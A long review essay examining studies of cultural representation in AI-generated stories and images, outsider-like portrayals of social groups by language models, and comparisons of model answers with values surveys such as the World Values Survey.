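Only one person annotated each story in the Indian study, so we don't know how many of the annotations another person from the same area would have agreed with. In the earlier focus groups, a participant objected to a story in which a groom performs the Kashi Yatra, a ritual where he pretends to renounce the world, because it was not part of their culture. The ritual is familiar at Tamil Brahmin weddings, so whether it counts as a mistake depends on which community's wedding the story describes. Ochieng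 and colleagues had several people score each story, and agreement ranged from good among Hausa participants to poor among those from the Xichangana community.

The annotators were also told in their guidelines that an AI system had written the stories, and were asked to mark anything wrong, awkward, out of place or clichéd. Knowing who wrote a text can change how people judge it, as the experiment with Cockney passages showed. Ochieng and colleagues asked for good points as well as bad, and participants felt that 86 per cent of the passages they marked connected the story with their culture. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but a count of faults alone can't show how much of a story readers recognised.

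Some of the prompts made clichés likely. One was for a story in which a local family introduces a tourist to unfamiliar traditions, and another was for a story that highlights a culture by describing its clothing, food and music. A human writer given the same instructions might well use clichés such as filter coffee.

The share of stories with at least one mark is a particularly poor measure because it depends heavily on the story's length and how picky the reader is. The prompts asked for about 1,000 words. If annotators' marks fell on stories at random, an average of two per story would leave 86 per cent of stories with at least one. The average of 5.4 marks per story is more informative, but it also needs to be compared with the average for stories written by people, which Bhagat and colleagues did not measure.

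Pranida and colleagues did include human-written stories, and these scored about the same as GPT-4o's on cultural relevance. Raters judged 96 per cent of both the human and GPT-4o stories culturally relevant in Sundanese, and 66 per cent of the human stories and 68 per cent of GPT-4o's in Javanese. The human stories did better on correctness, with 100 per cent in both languages against 80 per cent for GPT-4o in Sundanese and 96 per cent in Javanese. But the researchers had already discarded human stories that confused a second writer, and the texts were only five sentences long, which leaves little room for the accumulated small mistakes that Indian readers complained about.

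The Indian study's comparisons between models are more reliable than its estimate of the overall level of faults. Each annotator read stories by five of the six models, so a strict annotator would have lowered the results of nearly all of them. Differences between annotators are therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's lead over Aya. Newer models have since replaced most of the six and may make fewer mistakes. To measure how far the newer models still fall short of local writers, researchers could mix in stories by people from the same towns without telling the annotators which were which.

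## Which expectations go unstated?

A reader objected when a model wrote a story in which pakhala was served at a wedding feast. Someone from Odisha who was asked what matters in their culture would be unlikely to mention that pakhala doesn't belong there. Surveys tend to miss such unstated expectations, and the clearest evidence about them comes from studies of images.

### Why people leave out the obvious

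The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses his idea to explain what people leave out of picture captions. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it and where they are standing.

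Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between the world and what people write about it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes how writers take ordinary events for granted and discuss unusual ones at length, so ordinary events are under-represented in text in general. For instance, "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe".

More text doesn't solve the problem, because people leave out the same things however much they write. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. Models trained on more data did not automatically learn to reason about position or number, and adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either. Changing the instructions given to caption writers did help.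 For the same pictures, writers made two to three times as many statements about number and position under the instructions for two newer collections as under those for an older one.

The same reasoning should apply to culture, which that study did not cover. A Hindu who tells other Hindus about a cousin's wedding has no reason to mention the ceremonial fire, while a foreign guest might describe it at length. If this is typical, much of the web's text about everyday customs comes from outsiders or from insiders explaining themselves to outsiders, though nobody has measured how much. The effect of instructions also supports BLEnD's approach of asking about everyday details directly.

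### What a picture has to fill in

A sentence can leave out far more than a picture can. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example of "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet". A text-to-image model has to choose a particular breakfast and a particular animal. If the prompt is about a man counting money in a car, the model has to choose a currency and which side the steering wheel is on. It can crop or blur some details, but most of its assumptions are visible in the picture.

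*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of expectation: explicit ones, which are stated in the prompt, and implicit ones, which people from the culture assume without being told. Its standard example is the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". A picture of a couple in wedding clothes matches the words, but a Hindu viewer would also expect a sacred fire and a priest.

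Few implicit expectations apply in every case. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, give the example of chopsticks in a Chinese dining scene, but limit it to "many traditional dining contexts". They count a picture as culturally appropriate if it is plausible for the setting, so more than one version of a custom can be right.

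### How CulturalFrames tested four image models

The study covered Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Nayak and colleagues took descriptions of customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and had GPT-4o turn them into short prompts about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. Three people from each country then checked whether each prompt described something they might see there, and the researchers kept the 983 prompts that at least two of the three accepted.

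The Cultural Atlas draws on interviews with the communities it describes, but its purpose is to explain migrants' cultures to other Australians. The prompts therefore start from customs that someone thought outsiders would need explained, and may leave out situations too ordinary to explain.

Flux 1.0-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image each made one picture per prompt. Safety filters blocked 295 of the planned 3,932 pictures, mostly because Imagen 3 blocks many requests to depict children. Three native raters judged each of the remaining 3,637. Raters had to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and have spent most of their childhood there. For every country except China, they also had to still live there.

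Raters gave each picture 1 if it matched the prompt, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't. For any score below 1, they explained what was wrong and said whether it involved something explicit, something implicit or both. The guidelines illustrated the difference with people offering flowers to a statue of Saraswati, a Hindu goddess. The people, flowers and statue are explicit, while a temple or home altar, suitable clothes and Saraswati's veena (a stringed instrument) are implicit.

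### How often the pictures fell short

Raters gave less than full marks 44 per cent of the time. The paper reports that 68 per cent of these failures involved explicit expectations and 49 per cent implicit ones. The shares total more than 100 per cent because some pictures failed in both ways. The last column below, which is not from the paper, converts the shares into percentages of all ratings.

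| What the rater found wrong | Share of failures | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit elements only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit elements only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

In about 22 per cent of ratings, the rater found an implicit fault in the picture, and in about 30 per cent, an explicit one. Both figures include cases where the rater thought the picture was partly right.

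Models failed more often on what the prompt spelled out, but many of these explicit failures also involved unstated knowledge. One prompt asked for Chinese villagers at a Laba Festival porridge feast, and a rater objected that Laba porridge has at least eight ingredients, which the prompt hadn't specified. The words that raters most often marked as badly depicted included "Iranian", "Brazilian" and "Japanese", usually because the picture lacked something specific to the country or because the raters couldn't relate to what it showed. Prompts tend not to spell out what makes a family look Iranian, for example. The 49 per cent is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often unstated expectations were the problem.

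The mix of failures also depends on the model. GPT-Image followed prompts best, averaging 0.85 against 0.63 for Flux, and its failures were split about evenly between explicit and implicit. For Flux and Stable Diffusion, explicit failures made up the largest share. If newer models keep getting better at following the words of a prompt, implicit expectations will probably account for more of the remaining failures.

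About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit faults, compared with about half in India, China and South Africa and only a third in Japan and Iran. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models miss implicit expectations more often in Asia and the Middle East than in Europe and the Americas. Chile is an exception, since its raters also complained mostly about implicit faults. Because these figures are shares of comments, a country's implicit share can also be high simply because its pictures had few explicit faults. Rating habits may also differ between countries, since raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including image quality, which covers things like blur and misshapen hands.

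Raters often gave different scores to the same picture. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.32 for matching the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Some of the disagreement was about how serious an error was. For example, two raters noticed that the Laba porridge was wrong, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5.

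With only one picture per prompt, a fault could have been a fluke. To check, the researchers made four pictures for each of 20 prompts from India, Poland and China that had already drawn complaints. In every case, at least three of the four had the same fault. For example, when the prompt asked for visitors taking off their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, people kept their shoes on in all four.

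### Do stereotypes matter less than missing details?

Raters also flagged between 10 and 16 per cent of pictures, depending on the model, as containing a stereotype. These flags had a correlation of only −0.21 with the overall score, compared with 0.68 for how well the picture matched the prompt. Nayak and colleagues infer that stereotypes had less effect on raters' overall opinion.

That inference needs some care, because a rare event correlates only weakly with anything else unless its effect is very large. If raters flagged 13 per cent of pictures, a correlation of −0.21 means flagged pictures scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower than the others. So a stereotype may have mattered a lot in the few pictures where a rater saw one.

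Stereotypes are also hard to detect from a single picture, because one Pakistani man with a beard is unremarkable and the problem only appears when every man has one. In *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), evaluators from eight countries judged three Gemini-generated pictures for each prompt and reported stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of them. The evaluators' satisfaction was not strongly related to stereotypes. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but nothing demeaning, because the pictures showed the idealised country found in Switzerland's own tourist advertising.

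### From focus groups to "thick evaluation"

Scores like these measure how often something is wrong, but not how people decide that it is. In 2023, when many failures were blatant, Google researchers began studying this through focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, *AI's Regimes of Representation*). Participants saw that image models could imitate Monet but not Rabindranath Tagore or the Pakistani painter Sadequain. A prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, produced pictures with Hindi text. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches.

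The complaints covered three kinds of failure: not recognising a subject, defaulting to a dominant culture, and repeating tropes. The dominant culture wasn't always Western. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected that India stood in for all of South Asia, and Indian participants objected that upper-caste, northern customs stood in for India. One Indian participant compared the pictures to a "tourist's photos". Nearly half the participants were academics and all spoke English, so other South Asians might have objected to different things.

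A second study, *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), proposes a different way of evaluating models. It borrows the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that one eyelid closed, and a thick one explains what the wink meant. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz developed the idea for fieldwork, where the same movement might be a conspiratorial signal, a flirtation, a parody of someone else's wink or a rehearsal for one. By analogy, a thin evaluation checks whether a picture contains a sari, while a thick one examines what it means for this woman to be wearing one here.

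To see how people make such judgements, the researchers worked with 37 people: 15 in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. Participants suggested prompts about their own surroundings, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They commented on the resulting pictures alone, then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation. They found that participants used five criteria:

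| Criterion | What participants asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look as it should? | Models couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | No beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka, an island |
| Specificity | Does it belong to this group or region? | A sari looked northern, not Marathi |
| Coherence | Do the details and behaviour fit together? | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
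| Connotation | What does the picture imply about us? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

A photograph is enough to judge the Lotus Tower. The other criteria depend more on experience, and participants often couldn't explain their objections beyond saying "there's a vibe". In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, a Swiss participant found the images "kind of off" but couldn't say why. Expectations also changed with the setting. A Pakistani woman said that a crop top was "very me", but she didn't expect to see one on a woman in a bazaar.

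### What discussion added

Participants learned facts from each other. When the Pakistani workshop discussed the festival of Nauroz, one person described egg-breaking contests in Skardu, and another described music and sports. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. A rater from Lahore working alone might have marked a correct picture of the festival as wrong.

Discussion also brought out disagreements about what a picture should do. One participant asked whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and decided that this would not be accurate. Another said officials would want a flattering picture of Pakistan, while the group wanted stray cats and poles. When one woman defended pictures of traditional dress as typical, a man replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". He was objecting to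 the set of pictures as a whole, which raters can't do when they score one picture at a time.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that dialogue can change people's judgements as well as reveal them. The exchanges they print make this believable, but the researchers don't report how many participants changed their minds, or about what. Participants had commented on the pictures individually before the dialogue, so the researchers could have asked them to do so again afterwards and compared the comments. That would also have helped show whether people had learned something or had given way to a confident speaker.

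Kiden and colleagues set out to build a standard test from a long list of cultural elements, but abandoned it after workshop participants warned against a universal checklist. They settled on a mixed method in which evaluators write down what they expect before seeing any pictures, then score the pictures, then discuss them. The scores didn't always match what evaluators said in discussion. Irish evaluators laughed at all the alcohol in pictures of Irish families and gave the pictures fairly positive emotional ratings, which alone would have suggested that they were content. In discussion, however, one complained that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink", and the group's summary described an accumulation of microaggressions.

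### The case for thin measures

CulturalFrames can establish which of four models is best, and whether next year's model is better, at least for its own prompts, because every model received the same prompts and people from the same countries scored the results. Other researchers can repeat the study, and they can dispute its analysis because the figures are public. Workshops with thirty-seven people can't support these comparisons, and their findings depend more on who took part and how the researchers interpreted the transcripts.

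Thin measures are also much easier to apply at scale, especially when software does the scoring. Developers could not hold a workshop for every version of a model, but Chang and Chen used the CulturalFrames ratings to train a small model that scores a picture in about a fifth of a second.

The two approaches are compatible. Qadri and colleagues suggest thin measures for matters such as whether a landmark looks right, and thick ones for social meaning. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, combine the two by letting a community decide what to measure before anyone automates the measuring. They held workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants helped write scoring guides for pictures of objects such as a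 guide cane or Kerala's white and gold Kasavu saree, and the researchers then tested whether a model could apply the guides.

A scoring guide should work best for objects, whose details people can name. It is less likely to capture a "vibe", because it can only contain what somebody has put into words.

### What carries over to text?

Qadri and colleagues leave open how thick evaluation should work for text, but most of their five criteria seem to apply to writing too. The Indian readers complained about incorrectness, specificity and coherence in model-written stories, and their objections to clichés were partly about connotation. *CURE (2025)* also uses the term "thick evaluation", but for tests in which a language model has to justify its answers, with no community discussion.

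A picture of a Hindu wedding with no fire depicts a wedding without one, but readers of a story that doesn't mention the fire can assume it was there. The percentages CulturalFrames reports for pictures are therefore a poor guide to how often written descriptions fail. To check whether an omission in a story reflects missing knowledge, researchers could ask the model about the detail it left out, such as what the couple walked around. Text can also violate expectations that pictures seldom test, such as what a niece calls her uncle.

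Adding detail to prompts, the obvious remedy for images, may not suit text either. Nayak and colleagues had a model add details about the setting, people, objects and mood to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country. An automatic score for Flux's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. No human raters checked the new pictures, and some of the gain may have come from retrying prompts that had gone badly. But it makes sense that an image model does better when told to include the fire. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) similarly reports that prompts containing only a noun produce culturally neutral pictures, even though the models are capable of more.

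Spelling out details that people in a culture take for granted can make a story less authentic. By Grice's principle, people mention the obvious only when they think the reader doesn't know it. A narrator who explains that the guests took off their shoes before entering the temple, and that the couple married before a sacred fire, as is customary, seems to be addressing foreigners. An Indian reader could find every detail correct and still conclude that the writer is not from India.

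## Do models describe groups as outsiders do?

Model-written text about a group may seem like an outsider's work because models learn about the group mainly from people outside it. Researchers have tested this most directly on social groups in the United States, and there is less evidence about countries.

### Why a model might sound like an outsider

People seldom name their own group when they write. A woman in Osaka who posts about her lunch at a local restaurant has no reason to mention that she is Japanese, but a visitor reviewing the restaurant may well use the word. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that training text rarely comes with its author's identity. A model therefore learns to associate "Japanese" with whatever tends to appear near the word, and outsiders may have written much of that text.

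Second, Wang and colleagues expect a model to favour a group's most common opinions and neglect the rest, because training rewards accurate prediction of the next word.

This argument is weaker than the first. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's texts express one opinion and 40 per cent another. Models are usually trained with cross-entropy, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real continuation. A model that gives the two opinions probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent has a penalty of 0.98. The penalty is therefore lower for a model that reproduces the group's real mix of opinions. If a model's answers are much less varied than people's, the later training on people's ratings is a more likely cause.

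### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions for themselves, and 100 people outside the group answered as they thought a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) then answered each question 100 times, prompted to speak as a member of the group living in America.

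One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others covered political topics on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration and gun regulation. Participants also did annotation tasks, judging whether a message was toxic or rewriting a gloomy message more positively.

The researchers removed giveaway phrases such as "as a woman", then compared the answers using six measures. Two used shared words and word pairs, and two used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For both kinds, one measure was the average distance from a model's answer to all the human answers, and the other was the distance to the closest one. The last two measures compared answers on a five-point scale, such as how hard life seemed for the group. With four models, that made 24 comparisons per question.

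On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per group, the models leaned towards the outsiders' version in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, a model speaking as a person with impaired vision wrote that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

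Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, while other people often discuss non-binary and blind people. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. A stronger test would estimate how much of the text about each group comes from its members, then predict which groups the models will misportray.

The annotation tasks showed no such lean. Identity made little difference to people's answers or the models', so the models had few group differences to get wrong. This makes a model's labels less risky for such tasks, but doesn't show that it understands the groups.

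The size of the effect is also hard to judge from the counts. Members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by only a small margin. The six measures overlap, since they all describe the same replies. Both models and outsiders were answering as someone else, and people who do this may dwell on the identity more than people who have it.

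Some of the human answers probably came from language models. One researcher read the answers about life in America for four of the groups and estimated that six of the 100 outsiders answering as non-binary people had used a model, as had two of the 100 members. For women, the estimates were eight outsiders and no members. These answers stayed in the data, and a few of them could be the closest match to many of the models' replies. But only two of the six measures depend on the closest match, so this can't explain all 16 results for non-binary people.

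### Why are the answers so alike?

Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for almost every group and on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When asked about non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring a non-binary person's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", though one human participant used both "he" and "they".

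Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it write nonsense, and its answers still covered a narrower range of meanings than people's did.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the training that followed word prediction made OpenAI's models particularly uniform. All four models they tested were chat models, so their experiment can't show how varied the answers would be without that later training. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found extreme uniformity in Llama 3.3 70B, another model trained to follow instructions. When it answered opinion questions as members of American groups, it gave a single option a probability above 99.9 per cent in 88 per cent of cases. It was good at identifying the majority view but barely represented other views.

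The prompts explain part of the uniformity. The 100 people in each group had different jobs, families and home towns, while the model got the same short description 100 times. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the models invented personal details, such as a cat named George. In three of the four models, these details produced the widest range of answers, wider than labels for race, gender or age did.

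### Using names instead of labels

If the trouble comes from text that labels a group, a personal name might work better, because writing appears with its author's name more often than with a label for the author's race. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and used two names each for Black women, White men and White women. For Black men and women, names often brought the models' answers closer to those of real members, though not all the way, and there were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women.

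A name rarely reveals that someone is blind or non-binary, so this remedy is least useful for two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

Lutz and colleagues tested surnames with titles, such as "Ms. Garcia", on five openly available models. Compared with labels such as "a Hispanic woman", surnames led the models to use fewer words that set a group apart, such as "heritage" and "resilience". An interview format, in which the persona states their race and gender, had a similar effect. But using fewer such words doesn't necessarily make a self-description more authentic, because the model may have ignored the name and written a generic description.

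Their opinion questions are a better test because the models' answers can be compared with real people's. On these questions, surnames brought no clear gain in the best-performing model. Its average distance from real people's answers was about 0.14 with surnames, whatever the format, and 0.12 when an interview stated the identity explicitly. For random answers, the distance was 0.25.

Models can also misread names. One model turned a surname associated with Black Americans into "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, warn that treating a name as the main sign of identity can oversimplify that identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) argues that the choice of cue also affects what researchers conclude. Names are especially ambiguous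 as signs of country, since someone named Juan could be from Spain, Mexico or Los Angeles.

### Which places get left out?

The uneven supply of text may also affect which places a model mentions. In the 280 travel recommendations that Qadri and colleagues collected, eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never appeared: central, western and eastern Africa, central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia. Each request mentioned an interest, such as art, museums or spirituality. Southern Asia came up mostly in answers about spirituality, and African cities mostly when the user wanted "authentic places".

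In the other half of the study, crowdworkers marked the themes in 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. About 21 per cent of the descriptions of African cities covered culture, a significantly smaller share than for Europe and the Americas. About 20 per cent covered the economy, a larger share than for any other continent. So the model covered the two themes about equally often for African cities, but it wrote about culture more often elsewhere.

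These results show a skew, but they don't show whether the descriptions differ from what residents expect, because nobody asked residents what a description should contain. One description called Lagos the commercial nerve centre of Nigeria, and many people there might put that first too. They would be less likely to accept its false claim that Lagos is the capital.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that a claim of erasure requires a comparison with something better. Their definition has six parts, which the table applies to the descriptions of African cities:

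| Part | What researchers must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears | The cities' cultures |
| Object of analysis | Where it disappears | The model's descriptions |
| Background conditions | Which past pattern the text shouldn't repeat | Western media treating Africa mainly as a place to develop |
| Base knowledge | What information the text should reflect | Facts about the cities |
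| Alternative | What a better text would be like | As much about culture as for European cities |
| De-emphasis | How the real text falls short | Fewer descriptions cover culture |

Liu and colleagues inferred the alternative in the table because Qadri and colleagues do not state it. Equal coverage is a questionable standard, since the nine-country survey found that people in different countries care about different things. Researchers could instead ask residents what they expect and use their answers as the alternative.

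The comparison is simpler when a model edits someone's writing, because the original text is available. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested five models on 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models largely preserved the meaning but removed 37.1 per cent of the distinctive vocabulary and 71.5 per cent of the politeness conventions, for example by changing "Kindly" to "Please". Telling them to keep cultural features reduced the losses by 29 per cent. Whether this counts as erasure depends partly on what the writers asked for, because some may want the change.

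A much larger study, *The Silicon Gaze* (2026) by Kerche, Zook and Graham, used 20.3 million ChatGPT queries about places. The questions included "Where are people more beautiful?", and the answers favoured wealthier, Western regions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). Kerche and colleagues blame uneven historical data and design choices. They also consider the bias an intrinsic feature of generative AI, which an audit of one product cannot show. Questions that force a model to rank places may also reveal associations that would not appear in an ordinary description.

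### From American groups to national cultures

Language distinguishes countries from the groups that Wang and colleagues studied. The woman in Osaka may not write the word "Japanese", but she probably writes in Japanese, and a model answering in that language might draw on text like hers. Models should therefore sound most like outsiders when they answer in English, or when they describe peoples who have published little in their own languages. Black and White Americans mostly write in the same language, so results about them can't show how much language matters.

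*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) provides the closest evidence on countries. Five models, including GPT-4o, wrote scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in one of ten countries. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. It judged GPT-4o's reporter to be an outsider in 6.5 per cent of scripts set in the United States, 42 per cent in China, 51 per cent in India and 72.5 per cent in Papua New Guinea. The most distinctive words in the five models' scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism" for the United States, and "feathers" and "tribes" for Papua New Guinea.

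The proposed mechanism fits the pattern, but the imagined audience could also explain part of it. A reporter writing in English for an international readership has more reason to ask someone in Papua New Guinea to explain a ceremony than to ask an American to explain Thanksgiving. Wan and colleagues also had o4-mini judge the scripts, rather than people from the ten countries. They chose it because of how well it agreed with two expert annotators.

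In an early test, giving the model relevant material from Wikipedia and Reddit did not reduce the bias. Having models criticise and rewrite their scripts for fairness made their treatment of countries more equal, but mainly by making the reporter an outsider everywhere. In a smaller set of scripts, the most elaborate version of this method raised GPT-4o's outsider share from 0 to 80 per cent for the United States and from 41 to 89 per cent for India.

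Residents and visitors may also describe a country in similar terms, as the many landmarks in the nine-country survey suggest. Researchers need to know how the two groups' accounts differ before they can say that a model resembles outsiders. They could ask 100 Koreans and 100 Brazilians to describe South Korea, then repeat the exercise with Japanese people, who probably picture it differently from Brazilians. None of the studies of places described here made this comparison. The three models in the nine-country study made nearly identical errors, but the counting method could have produced these, so they can't substitute for the comparison.

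### Do newer models do better?

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 support the finding that models give too little variety, but the results are mixed on whether models exaggerate the differences between groups.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with particular characteristics. They calculated how much of the variation in the answers each characteristic explained. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

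This can occur alongside flattening, though the researchers call the two opposites. Suppose differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within them contribute 9, so group membership explains 10 per cent of the total. If a model keeps the gaps between groups the same but reduces the variance within groups to 1, membership explains 50 per cent. The models in this study also made the gaps between groups two to four times as wide as the real ones, so their groups were both too uniform and too far apart.

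In the American survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, so the most dramatic figures are not typical. Sample size could account for some of the excess, because Chen and colleagues had about 100 simulated respondents per question, against thousands of real ones. With 100 people in seven groups, group membership would appear to explain about 6 per cent of the variation in answers even if the two were unrelated.

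They found the same exaggeration in a survey of values covering 63 countries. But Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimated how much societies differ in rating everyday behaviour. The tasks may explain the difference. A model answering as a particular kind of person may exaggerate that person's typical traits, while one estimating an average may stay close to a middle value.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports more favourable results on group differences. Its simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people did, but for three of the four characteristics tested, all except political ideology, their answers correctly indicated which questions would divide groups and in which direction. Results were worse in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), where models answered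 as members of Bangladeshi religious, gender and political groups. All the models performed well below real people.

These newer tests compare models with members of a group but not with outsiders imitating them, so they can't show whether current models' descriptions are still closer to the outsiders' version. They suggest that greater capability alone won't remove the caricature. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

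## Can values surveys measure the same thing?

The most common way to compare a model with a country is to give the model a questionnaire that people in that country have already answered. Researchers then don't have to recruit thousands of people themselves, which Google did for its open survey in 13 countries. They usually use one of two questionnaires. The World Values Survey has covered religion, family, politics and morals since 1981, and its latest completed round, from 2017 to 2022, includes more than 60 countries. The Values Survey Module, which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from a study of employees at an international company, has 24 questions whose answers combine into six scores, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

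### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Suppose a survey asks how important religion is in people's lives. The table shows invented percentages for a country's and a model's answers, next to an even split.

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Model | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one row into another. The calculation starts by adding up each row from left to right. The people's running totals are 50, 80, 95 and 100, and the model's are 20, 50, 80 and 100. The gaps between them are 30, 30, 15 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 75, so the average answer has to move 0.75 of a step. Dividing this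 by three steps, the largest possible move on this scale, gives a distance of 0.25. Subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.75, and the researchers average these scores over all the questions.

The even split also scores 0.75, although it expresses no view, so a score that looks high may mean little. Comparing average answers would be simpler but would hide disagreement. If half a country says "very" and half says "not at all", its average matches that of a model that splits its answers between the two middle options. The Wasserstein method gives that model only 0.67.

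Liu and colleagues applied the method to 144 questions and 66 countries and territories, asking eight models to state the percentages themselves. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States. As a baseline, the researchers also scored the average of all countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as this baseline for the United States and higher for some rich countries, but lower for most countries. For Chile, it scored almost as high as it did for the United States, but still below the baseline.

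### How Western are the answers?

*Which Humans?* argued early on that language models have a Western tilt. Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. They were closest to answers from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

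The paper's best-known figure is a correlation of −0.70 between GPT's resemblance to a country's people and that country's cultural distance from the United States. The abstract links this figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from these survey answers, in the 49 countries with a distance score. GPT's resemblance to a country's people was even more closely related to the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85, so its tilt toward the West may have as much to do with wealth as with Western culture. Although GPT was closest to Americans overall, it was unlike the people of any country, including the United States, on two of the main dimensions along which countries differ.

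In later studies, the countries that models matched best were not all Western. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models from American, French and Chinese companies in 11 languages. When asked in these languages to answer as a human, the models matched the same four countries best, whichever company had made them. Correlations with people's answers averaged 0.75 for Germany, 0.73 for the United States, 0.71 for the Netherlands and 0.68 for Japan, but only 0.14 for Egypt and 0.10 for India. People in the four best-matched countries give similar answers, so a model that resembles one country will tend to resemble the others.

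The models were fairly neutral on most topics but liberal on social tolerance. For example, people in different countries disagree more about whether homosexuality is justifiable than about any other question in the set, but the models rated it highly justifiable in most settings. On such questions, models may be more liberal than Western publics. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a test by The Economist in which most of 25 leading models came out as more secular and more in favour of personal freedom than the liberal democracies nearest to them. xAI's Grok also favoured personal freedom but was more traditional than nearly every country.

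*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different pattern, in which models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of six cultural dimensions. A model that hardly changes its answers from country to country will seem to represent whichever countries are near that middle.

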